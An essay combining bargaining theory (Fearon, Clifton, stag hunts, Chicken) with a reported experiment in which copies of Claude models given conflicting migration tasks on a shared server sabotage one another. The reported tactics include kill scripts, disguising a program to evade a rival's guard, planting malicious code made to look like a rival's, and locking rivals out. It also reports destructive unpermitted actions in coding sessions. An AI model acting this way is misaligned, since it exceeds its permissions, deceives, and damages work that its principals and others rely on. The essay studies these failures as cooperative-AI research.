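# Can AI agents with conflicting values settle disputes by signalling and negotiation before acting against each other?

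## What would it mean to settle a dispute before acting?

A language-model agent is a language model with a goal, a set of tools and some freedom to act over many steps. People and companies now use these agents in shared codebases, markets and computer networks, where one agent's success sometimes prevents another's. When goals conflict in this way, an agent can start working against the other immediately, or it can first identify the other agent, state its own goal and try to negotiate an agreement.

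Suppose two agents share a server that can run only one version of a program. One has orders to rewrite the program from Python into Rust, the other into Go, and neither knows that the other exists. When the Rust agent puts its version live, the Go version disappears, and the Go agent, finding its work gone, puts it back. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind among three copies of one Claude model, which were soon disabling each other's accounts and running scripts that killed competing processes on a loop. Nothing in the set-up forced them to do this. An agent could have left a line in the repository naming its task and asking who else was working on the program, which might have been enough to bring in a human.

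An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *counter-action* is a step by which one agent, because of the conflict, blocks, damages or disables another agent or its work. Killing the Go process because it competes is a counter-action, but overwriting a file by accident is not. *Escalation* is a move to a more harmful kind of counter-action than those used so far, such as going from stopping the other agent's process to locking that agent out of the server. The *disagreement outcome* is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. On the server, that could be endless redeployments and an unusable program, or a win for whichever agent first removes the other's access. An agent has no reason to accept terms worse than the disagreement outcome it expects. A *truce* is an agreement by all parties to stop counter-actions, whether or not it settles the underlying dispute.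 For example, the two agents could agree to stop killing each other's processes while still disagreeing about Rust.

### Where conflicts come from

The mildest conflicts come from misunderstandings, in which agents have compatible aims but one misreads the other or follows a different convention. For *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. Although both models had the same aim of clearing a path, together they failed to do so in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. These were GPT-3.5 models, which are now old, and they had no chance to compare rules first. Agents that do have that chance can easily resolve this kind of conflict if one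 announces what it will do and the others follow. As Hammond and colleagues point out, the announcer has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

Disputes over incompatible tasks are harder to settle. Even if the Rust agent and the Go agent truthfully tell each other everything they know, only one of them can get its language. But the aim came from a principal, who can change the instruction. Anthropic reports that in many of the runs that ended well, the agents came to see "conflicting directives rather than hostility", cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

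That exit depends on principals who are willing to use it. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, imagine two states that deploy agents for cyber attack and cyber defence. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get it further into the network, the defending agent learns that active defence works better than passive defence, and each escalates in response to the other. Either state could call its agent off, but both may be unwilling to, because the agents' dispute is the states' own. Making each agent more faithful to its principal does not help here. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that alignment with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge.

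The hardest conflicts to settle are between final values, the things an agent pursues for their own sake and not because somebody assigned them. Two agents have conflicting values when their final aims cannot all be fully satisfied. Nobody can withdraw such an aim, because it doesn't come from an instruction. A developer might retrain one of the models, but that would replace a party to the dispute rather than settle it. The agents can only look for an arrangement that gives each of them part of what it wants, without a referee whom both already obey. This is a reason for caution with experiments like Anthropic's, because agents that stop fighting and call for a human are using an option that agents with conflicting values would not have.

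### The steps of a settlement

For the two agents on the server to reach terms before either touches the other's work, a number of things have to go right, roughly in this order:

1. An agent has to notice the interference. A vanished process can look like an ordinary crash. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treated the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one of the things that bear on whether states cooperate.
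2. It has to recognise another agent behind the interference, and not a bug, a scheduled job or a colleague tidying up.
3. It has to reach that agent. There may be no channel for the purpose. Anthropic's agents made do with commit messages (the notes that accompany a change to the code) and text files.
4. The two have to exchange information that each can believe. An agent that means to carry on deploying can also write that it has stopped.
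5. They have to find terms that both prefer to the disagreement outcome.
6. They have to keep the terms. A kill script that one of them started an hour ago and forgot about will break a truce as surely as bad faith will.

Any one step can fail even when all the others would have worked. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give an everyday case in which only the last step is missing. A driver blocks the road while waiting for another car to leave a parking space. The driver would gladly let the cars behind go past, but one of them might then take the space. Everybody understands the situation, and there are terms they would all prefer to sitting there. But the drivers behind have no way to commit themselves, that is, to restrict their own later choices so that the first driver can rely on it.

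Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The first three roughly match the steps above. Institutions, from informal norms to courts, can instead take over steps that the parties would otherwise have to manage alone. If every agent had to post a notice before deploying to a shared server, the Go agent would have known at once that another agent was using it and whom to contact.

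### What counts as success

"The agents settled it" can describe very different events. Suppose someone runs the server dispute three times. In the first run, the agents write to each other and agree to let the principal choose, and neither touches the other's work. In the second, they kill each other's processes forty times before reaching the same agreement. In the third, one agent locks the other out within a minute, and nothing more happens.

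Only the first run reaches a settlement before any counter-action. The second reaches one after forty counter-actions. The third has only one counter-action but no settlement, which can happen when one side wins quickly or gives up. The second run therefore looks as good as the first if we count only agreements, but far worse than the third if we count only counter-actions.

Anthropic sorts the endings of its runs into force, passivity and truce. In some runs, one agent first ended the conflict by force, then the agents undid this and reached a truce. A high rate of truces can therefore follow a lot of fighting. Similarly, an experimenter who sees fewer attacks when agents can talk has learned something useful about damage, but would need the order of events to know whether any pair reached an agreement before attacking.

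### Three small games

What each side stands to gain from attacking determines which of the six steps is the obstacle. Game theorists compare these cases using tables. Two players choose at the same time, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first, with higher numbers being better. The numbers below come from Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, but "hold back" and "attack" replace the usual "cooperate" and "defect". A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

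Clifton also borrows two measures that distinguish the games. *Greed* is what a player gains by attacking instead of holding back when its opponent holds back, and *fear* is the same gain when its opponent attacks.

In the **Prisoner's Dilemma** both are positive (1 and 1).

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Attack** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player does one point better by attacking, whatever the other does, so two rational players both attack and get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by both holding back. Talk alone does not change this, since each player still gains by breaking a promise to hold back. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that each player would give up the power to defect if the others lost it as well. He also observed that defection is no longer the only rational response if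 the players keep meeting indefinitely.

The **stag hunt** keeps the fear (1) and takes away the greed (−1).

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Attack** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who catch the stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but lose it if one chases a rabbit. Every player most prefers mutual restraint, but mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria. With these payoffs, a player should expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. This is the structure of a *security dilemma*, in which each side would keep the peace if it were sure of the other but fears being attacked first. Jervis used the phrase more narrowly, to mean that many measures that make one state safer make others less safe. For example, Britain needed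 a navy to protect its shipping, but that navy inevitably threatened every country with a coast. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later appraisal of his article, credits him with explaining how states with "fundamentally compatible goals" still end up at war.

Jervis notes that voicing a suspicion in a stag hunt can make things worse, because it gives the others more reason to fear a defection. He also notes that much depends on how badly a player does if it holds back and is attacked. If that payoff in the table rises from 0 to 0.5, a player needs to believe only that the other is more than one-third likely to hold back. A party that can survive a first attack, such as an agent on the server with good backups, can therefore wait to see what the other does.

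In **Chicken**, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Greed is positive (1) but fear is negative (−9), because meeting an attack with an attack is the worst thing a player can do.

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Attack** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In two equilibria, one side attacks and the other gives way, and each player prefers the one in which it attacks. In a third, both choose at random. With these numbers, each attacks one time in ten, and they collide one time in a hundred. Chicken also rewards committing first, so an agent that is still asking questions when its opponent commits loses the round. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel, for example, forces the other to swerve. Clifton worries that AI agents, or the people in charge of them, may rush to commit to threats for the same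 reason.

None of these tables includes negotiation. Clifton warns that real disputants know things about their own strength and costs that the other side does not, and that they can bargain and watch each other over long periods. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, goes further and argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The games are still useful names for what goes wrong: temptation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, lack of assurance in the stag hunt, and a quarrel over who gives way in Chicken.

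### Where the question comes from

Scholars worked this out for states long before anyone applied it to software. Jervis began from the fact that no authority can make and enforce international law, so a state that cooperates may face disaster if others do not. Agents with different owners are often in a similar position, coming to a dispute with, as Anthropic puts it, "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

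Clifton's research agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, applied the theory to AI, drawing on models of bargaining before wars. It named three abilities that might make machines different from states: making credible commitments, modifying themselves or creating successors, and modelling other agents. In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed "Cooperative AI" as a separate field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They called for more work on mixed motives, where interests partly clash and trust and deception become problems. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni then took up a question that is awkward for the whole programme: when is it enough that each system does what its overseers intend?

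In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report by Hammond and colleagues that separates miscoordination, where agents share a goal and still fail, from conflict, where their goals differ. The report uses "conflict" to mean any outcome that could be better for one party without being worse for another, so a difference in goals is not enough. At the time, AI systems with partly opposed interests did not yet interact in large numbers, and many of the results on how they might commit themselves or make themselves transparent to each other were still theoretical. Clifton had also questioned five years earlier whether a theory of rational players fits such systems at all, since a trained model may rely on a mix of heuristics that no utility function captures well.

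## Why would agents fight when both could gain by agreeing?

A trained model may not reason like the players in game theory, but those players are a useful starting point, because if perfectly rational agents can end up fighting, better reasoning alone will not keep AI agents at peace. Rational agents seem to have no reason to fight. Suppose the Rust agent and the Go agent spend an hour killing each other's processes, and the Rust agent wins. Both would have preferred to reach the same result without the fight.

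Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that even a war both governments wanted is wasteful, because both would have been better off with the same outcome and no fighting. He complained that most explanations of war gave reasons why fighting might look attractive but didn't explain what stopped the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred. He set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while others suffer the harm. He thought both kinds mattered, but wanted to know whether wars would happen without them.

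### The bargaining range

Let A and B dispute a prize that each values at 1, and let x be the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the fight costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB.

- A expects p − cA from fighting, so it prefers any split with x > p − cA.
- B expects 1 − p − cB from fighting, so it prefers any split with 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x < p + cB.

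Any split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better for both sides than fighting. These splits form the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of fighting, so the range exists whenever that total is positive.

In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 between them, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

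A big difference in strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win 90% of the time and each side's cost is 0.1, the range for A's share runs from 0.8 to 1. B should accept a small share, because fighting would gain it nothing on average. A's confidence of winning therefore explains why it demands a large share, but doesn't explain why the two would fight.

The costs in the formula are relative to how much each agent values the prize, so an agent that cares intensely about Rust has a low cA even if it uses as much computing time on the fight as any other agent would.

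Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. There must be one true probability that A wins, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side must prefer a 50% chance of the whole prize to a certain half. And the prize must be divisible. He then asked what could keep rational sides from settling inside the range, and gave three answers: private information that a side has reason to misstate, an inability to commit to a deal, and a prize that nobody can split, which he found the least convincing.

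### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Suppose A can make one demand, and B must either accept it or fight. If A knows B's costs of fighting, it demands p + cB, the most B will accept, and B agrees. A gets the better deal, but neither side loses anything to fighting.

Now suppose A doesn't know B's costs. Let p = 0.5 and cA = 0.1, so that a fight is worth 0.4 to A. B's cost is 0.05 with probability 0.4 and 0.35 otherwise. B will accept a demand of up to 0.55 if its cost is low and up to 0.85 if its cost is high. A need only consider demanding 0.55 or 0.85, since any demand in between is as likely to be rejected as 0.85 and gives A less if B accepts.

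| A's demand | If B's cost is low (40%) | If B's cost is high (60%) | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.85 | B fights, A gets 0.40 | B accepts, A gets 0.85 | 0.67 |

Demanding 0.85 gives A more on average, so a rational A takes the risk, and a fight follows 40% of the time. Each fight destroys 0.15 in total, although any split between 0.4 and 0.55 would have suited both sides. A would make the safer demand only if it thought the chance of a low-cost B was above two-thirds.

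A cannot learn B's costs by asking. A high-cost B gets 0.45 if A believes its costs are low and only 0.15 if A knows the truth, so it will claim low costs, just as a low-cost B would. Fearon proved that in this kind of game, an announcement that carries no penalty for B changes neither A's demand nor the risk of a fight, at least in equilibria where A does not choose its demand at random.

Strength can be private too, and B may have reasons to hide it as well as to exaggerate it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance, provided that it attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia did about both armies, and if it could have convinced the Russians of what it knew, they might have compromised. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained in detail how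 it planned to win, winning would have become harder. An AI agent that has found a flaw that lets it lock its opponent out of a server faces the same problem. The best way to prove its strength is to demonstrate the flaw, but the opponent could then repair it.

In the $100 example, if each side were certain of victory, each would insist on at least $80 and there would be no deal. Fearon argued that this explanation is incomplete, because two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances. If they disagree, he reasoned, something must have stopped them from sharing what they know.

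### Would a better procedure help?

Sealed bids, a mediator or several rounds of offers might work better than a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. But *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) showed that no procedure can be perfect for one basic kind of bargaining.

They considered a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but sees the other's value as a random draw from some interval. The two draws are independent, the intervals overlap, every value inside them is possible, and both people are risk-neutral. Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

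- transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does;
- make honesty each side's best policy if the other side is honest;
- leave each side expecting no loss from taking part, whatever its own value;
- work without money from outside.

The theorem also covers ordinary haggling, in which people bluff, despite its condition about honesty. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can build an equivalent procedure in which each side privately reports its true value to a broker, who then bluffs on its behalf.

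If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades but loses only about 16% of the possible benefit, because the missed trades are the ones with the least to gain. Getting every worthwhile trade would require an outside subsidy averaging at least 1/6, which equals the expected benefit from trade.

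The theorem doesn't show that private information makes some fighting inevitable. It may not hold when each side has only a few possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, with even odds for each. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two people can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

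The most important difference between a trade and a dispute is that a buyer and a seller may have nothing to gain from each other. Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that the impossibility result holds when gains from trade are uncertain. In a dispute where fighting is always costly, both sides know that some settlement would be better than fighting. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore reworked the analysis for disputes, letting either side reject the terms and fight at any stage. Their results depend on what the sides are unsure about.

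If the agents are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, some procedures ensure that they never fight, but the terms then cannot depend on what each side privately knows. In the worked example, both sides would accept an equal split, because it gives A 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it would get by fighting, and gives B 0.5 instead of 0.45 or 0.15. The 40% chance of a fight arises because A can name its own terms and hold out for more.

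When AI agents are unsure of each other's strength and a fight would do them little harm, any negotiation procedure in which agreement is voluntary leaves some chance of a fight. Both may have good private reasons to think they are strong, and the smallest shares they would accept can then add up to more than the whole prize. A hidden exploit or reserve of computing power is therefore a harder obstacle to agreement than hidden impatience.

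### Deals that one side would break

Two sides can also know everything about each other and still fail to settle, because one of them would break any deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated meetings do not help, because a gunslinger killed after trusting the other cannot retaliate.

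An advantage to attacking first can rule out a peaceful split. Let the prize be worth 1, and let pf be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and ps its chance if B does. Let cA and cB be what each side loses by fighting. Each side will accept a split only if it gets at least what it could expect from a surprise attack, so A's share x must lie between pf − cA and ps + cB. No such split exists when pf − ps > cA + cB. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each side then needs at least 0.6 of the prize to refrain from attacking, but those shares add up to more than the whole prize. If both could give up surprise attacks, both would prefer an equal split to fighting.

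Fearon doubted that wars between states often start this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he found none who thought that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems worse. The extreme case is easier to imagine on a shared server, because an agent that revokes another's credentials may win in a single step. Good backups, or a rule that no agent can remove another's access alone, would raise ps and restore the bargaining range.

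Changes in strength over time can have the same effect. Suppose the prize pays 1 in every period and each side values a period at 0.9 of the one before, so owning the prize permanently is worth 10. A fight costs each side 1 and permanently decides who owns the prize. Side A would win with probability 0.5 today and 0.8 from the next period on. Fighting today is worth 4 to each side and sharing equally forever is worth 5, so both should want to share.

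But from the next period on, A will be strong enough to demand 0.9 of the prize, and B's best choice will be to give in. The most A can offer B now is the whole prize for one period. B would then get 1 today and 0.1 in each later period, worth 1.9 in total. B expects 4 from attacking today, so it attacks. In general, B attacks when δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on the next period and p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning now and later.

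B attacks because it can foresee the terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears a later attack or misunderstands A. An agent that learns its rival will receive administrator rights tomorrow has the same reason to act before then.

A might benefit from giving up some of its new strength, if it can. Fearon notes that in classical balance-of-power politics, when a state gained territory, other states expected it to allow them compensating gains. The rival on the server could turn down the administrator rights, or ask for both agents to get them.

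The same problem arises when the thing in dispute would make whoever gets it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. Agents bargaining over computing power or access rights could fail to agree for the same reason, even though these are easy to divide.

### Prizes that cannot be split

The server can run only one version of the program, so the Rust agent and the Go agent cannot split it 60/40. When a prize cannot be divided, no compromise seems possible. Fearon's historical example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War.

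One way round this is a *side payment*, in which the side that gets the prize compensates the other with something else. States have bought disputed land, as the United States bought Louisiana from France. On the server, the Rust agent might get this program while the Go agent chooses the language for the next one. But agents can only trade what they are free to give away, and an agent with one narrow task may have no authority over the next program.

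Another way is to take turns or draw lots. According to Fearon, Mafia dons have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and avoid wars. The odds in a lottery can also reflect the two sides' strength. Clifton describes two countries that trust the same war simulator and let one simulated war decide who gets a territory. If the territory is worth d and the first country would win with probability p, it can expect pd − c from a real war, where c is its cost of fighting, and pd from the simulated one. The other country also saves c.

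If nobody can split the prize, the two sides can still agree to draw lots for it, as Powell (2006) also argued against Fearon's third explanation. With even odds and a fighting cost of 0.1, both sides prefer a coin toss, worth 0.5, to a fight, worth 0.4. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still get 0.4 by fighting. Unless something holds it to the result, it will fight, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to agree to the toss. This example illustrates Powell's conclusion that the real problem is commitment.

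### When there is nothing to agree on

All of these deals work only if both sides want to avoid the losses a fight would bring. Agents with conflicting values can meet this condition. One may want a forest cleared and the other may want it preserved, but neither wants to spend its budget on fighting.

Agents with strictly opposed values, however, cannot both gain by agreeing, because anything that makes one better off makes the other worse off. For example, one agent might want as many copies of a file as possible and the other as few as possible, with neither caring about the resources they use up. In Fearon's terms, cA + cB is then zero, and so is the width of the range.

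If agents value each other's losses, the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting narrows and can disappear. Suppose each side subtracts s times the other's payoff from its own. The width of the range is then (cA + cB)(1 − s)/(1 + s). With p = 0.5 and fighting costs of 0.1 each, agents without spite (s = 0) can settle anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If s is 0.5, they can settle only between about 0.47 and 0.53. If s is 1, each cares as much about hurting the other as about helping itself, and the range disappears. When only one side is spiteful, some range remains for any finite s, but if s is large, the other side must accept little more than it would get from fighting.

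A taste for gambling need not prevent a settlement. If an agent values a share x of the prize at x², half the prize is worth 0.25 to it, less than the 0.4 it expects from the fight, so two such agents would refuse an equal split. But a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each, so they could settle that way instead if both would honour the result.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton thinks agents are unlikely to be purely spiteful, or so "unforgiving" that they would rather punish an opponent forever than accept anything but their preferred terms. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as broadly capable as a person or more so.) Milder versions of these traits are a more realistic worry, since they narrow the range of agreements both sides would accept and so make hidden information and broken promises more dangerous. Training could produce them by accident.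 If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's.

### Would more capable agents always settle?

If agents fight because of hidden information and an inability to commit, highly capable AI agents might be able to remove both causes. Clifton sets out this optimistic case before questioning it. Two AGIs would have two options that governments lack. They could let each other inspect copies of themselves, which would reveal each side's costs and strength. They could also build and hand power to a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty, so neither would have to fear that the other would break it.

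Perfectly transparent and trustworthy agents could probably settle most disputes without fighting, but capable agents might not always do so. Clifton's post, part of a 2022 series by Clifton and colleagues, gives several conditions under which advanced systems would fight even though fighting leaves them worse off.

**Agents may learn how to start a destructive conflict well before they learn how to inspect one another or design trustworthy successors.** There are already early signs of this. For example, Anthropic's agents had effective ways to attack each other but only improvised ways to make promises.

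**Becoming transparent may take too long.** An agent that spends months building a more transparent successor may fall behind a rival that uses the time to get stronger. Each might therefore be afraid to go first, even if both would prefer everyone to be transparent.

**Some information may be too hard to show.** How hard an agent would fight might depend on so many things that predicting it would require compute-intensive simulations. It may also be hard to verify that an agent has disclosed its real information.

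**An agent that can disclose information may have no reason to.** In the worked example, suppose a low-cost B could prove its costs. A would then demand 0.55, leaving B with 0.45, which is exactly what B expects from the fight. A would keep everything saved by not fighting. If giving the proof reduces B's payoff at all, or reveals a weakness, B does better to stay silent and fight. A could promise to share the saving, but once it had seen the proof, its best demand would again be 0.55, so B would need a binding promise before disclosing anything. Clifton argues that agents able to tie disclosure to commitments in this way always have an efficient outcome available, so it is important to find out whether real agents can do this.

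B sometimes has an incentive to reveal its strength. If everybody knows that B could prove how strong it is, A will take silence as a sign of weakness. This incentive is weaker when B cannot prove its strength without also exposing a secret technology that A could copy or disable.

**Agents may commit to incompatible demands.** Each may bind itself before it knows what the other has done, as when both drivers in the game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels. More reliable commitments make conflict harder to avoid in this case, because neither agent can back down.

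The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises a problem that Fearon's reasoning excluded. He argued that rational sides with the same information would agree about their chances. But two AI systems trained separately by different developers may start from different assumptions, and there may be no neutral way to decide whose are right. Given the same evidence, one could take a threat seriously while the other considers it a bluff. According to the article, even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, partly for this reason and partly because clever bargainers can still disagree about which settlement is acceptable.

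None of this makes conflict between advanced agents likely. Clifton claims to have listed the ways it could happen between agents that maximise expected utility, apart from some implausible cases, but doesn't estimate how often it would. Still, the list is enough to refute the simple argument that agents clever enough to see that conflict is wasteful would avoid it.

Clifton warns that improving these abilities a little could even make things worse, because agents whose threats are more credible may commit to carrying them out more often. A's demand of 0.85 already depends on this kind of commitment. If A couldn't hold itself to that demand, it would be tempted to lower it to 0.55 as soon as B refused. A high-cost B would expect this and refuse too, so demanding 0.85 would no longer be worth the risk.

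## What do AI agents with incompatible tasks do when they meet?

In Fearon's account, rational sides fight because bargaining fails. But in Anthropic's server experiment, with every model tested, the agents started sabotaging each other before any of them tried to bargain. Each agent's only private information was its own instructions, which it had no obvious reason to hide.

### The set-up

Each run used four virtual machines (simulated computers). Three each had a copy of the same Claude model, working through Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model edit files and run commands. The fourth held the Python backend of an application, the part that runs on a server. Anthropic told each copy to move this backend to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs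 with each model. The models included the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, as well as Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

The three agents had conflicting tasks, but probably not conflicting values. They were copies of one model, so they presumably shared any final aims, except those that refer to the agent itself, such as "I should finish my work". This should make the dispute easier to settle than most.

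Other features of the set-up made negotiation harder. At least some agents had full administrator powers on the shared machine, which gave a large advantage to whoever attacked first. The agents also had no obvious place to talk. Anthropic doesn't report a version in which they started with a shared message board or a warning that others were at work, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the fighting either would have prevented.

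### From interference to sabotage

The first harm in a run could easily be an accident, because deploying one version replaces another. The agent that loses its work can then ask what happened or treat the loss as an attack. Anthropic found that all the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'.

The sabotage became more aggressive over time, and some of it copied itself. Much of the sabotage relied on disguise. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's guard program would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 gave its kill script a harmless-sounding name. Some agents planted malicious code that seemed to belong to a rival.

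Tricks like these can make a later settlement harder. If the Rust agent finds hostile code that appears to come from the Go agent, it may retaliate against the wrong party. Once it knows that its rivals fake their identities, it also has less reason to believe a note from one of them claiming to have stopped. Agents that attack before they negotiate therefore enter the negotiation with good reasons to distrust each other.

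Some agents did think about the consequences of going further. One copy of Mythos Preview noticed that it could revoke the other two agents' access. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless deployment war that would leave the program unusable. Like Fearon's sides, the agent was comparing an attack with what it would get if nobody gave way. In the passage Anthropic quotes, it considered only those two options, though it could also have asked its colleagues what they were trying to do.

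### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent ends the conflict by taking away the others' access, for example by locking their accounts.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one refuse to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree to a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** none of these has happened after four hours.

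Truces here include agreements that one agent should win, as in the tournaments some Mythos 5 agents held, and agreements to stop and ask a human.

About 118 of 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some kind of ending within two hours, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of runs unresolved.

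Chance is a poor explanation for the Mythos 5 result. With 118 truces in 120 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 94% to over 99%. But Anthropic repeated the same dispute 120 times, so that estimate is specific to this server. We can't infer from it how often Mythos 5 would reach a truce in a dispute over a budget or a shared database.

### Truces that followed attacks

The 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes runs in which one agent locked the others out and the truce came only after the lockout was reversed, so it overstates how often the agents talked instead of fighting. According to Anthropic, the Mythos models "often" locked out other agents before resolving the conflict productively.

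We don't know how often the agents settled before one acted against another. Anthropic says it "consistently" saw a turf war, which suggests peaceful runs were rare, but it doesn't say how many there were. If the first message nearly always came after the first attack, talking helped end the fights but didn't prevent them.

The reversed lockouts are surprising under bargaining theory. An agent that has locked out its rivals has already fought and won everything in dispute, so it has no reason to negotiate. If the winner itself restored the others' access, it must have cared about something other than its assigned task. It may have thought that its principal would disapprove, or that it had treated the other agents badly. Some of what the agents wrote fits this. Many truces came with apologies for malicious behaviour, and one copy of Opus 4.8 admitted that it had "behaved badly" while its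 peers had acted with integrity.

This is good news about these models, but an agent that wanted Rust for its own sake might have no such reason to reopen a dispute it had won.

Being copies of each other may also have helped the agents. Anthropic found in other experiments that copies often make the same choices. When it set 30 of them to build a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate, the agents all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once, which lowered everyone's score.

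Because the copies on the server are similar, if one mistakes an accident for an attack, the other two are likely to make the same mistake, which could start the fight sooner. But if one copy later comes up with a fair way to stop, the others are likely to find it fair too. If a Claude agent meets another company's model, that model could be slower to attack, but it could also be unmoved by an apology.

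### Why did some models find a way out?

Anthropic suspects that two things matter, the first being whether a model considers what the other agents are thinking and can foresee how they will react. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating to carry out their own instructions because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

This is plausible but incomplete. The copy of Opus 4.6 that disguised its Rust program had worked out what the TypeScript agent's guard program was looking for and how to fool it. But it apparently hadn't considered why the TypeScript agent wanted to protect its program, or what that agent might accept instead. An agent can therefore be good at predicting its opponent's next move and still be bad at finding a deal. Training agents to predict each other better might improve their sabotage as much as their diplomacy.

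Anthropic also doesn't report a separate measure of how well each model understood the others. One way to test the explanation is to stop each run early, ask every agent what it thinks the others are trying to do, and see whether those that answer correctly are more likely to reach a truce.

The second explanation is autonomy. Agents keep working until they finish or reach an obstacle they can't get past, and more capable models get past more obstacles without help. People usually want this, but to an agent with this habit, a rival's process can look like one more obstacle. Anthropic wants agents to make important decisions without supervision and also to know when to stop and ask. Training for both is difficult because a situation that calls for persistence may look to the agent a lot like one that calls for a question.

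Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, provides some support for this. Researchers collected internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without proper permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. They cut off each session just before the destructive step and had several models continue it for up to eight actions.

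Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions tended to have wider effects, for example by changing a shared database instead of local code. Such behaviour occurred in only 1–2% of sessions, even though Anthropic had chosen situations that would provoke it. So although Mythos 5 reached a truce in almost every run, it was not especially careful with other people's property when it worked alone. Anthropic describes its destructive behaviour as overeagerness, which the autonomy explanation would predict.

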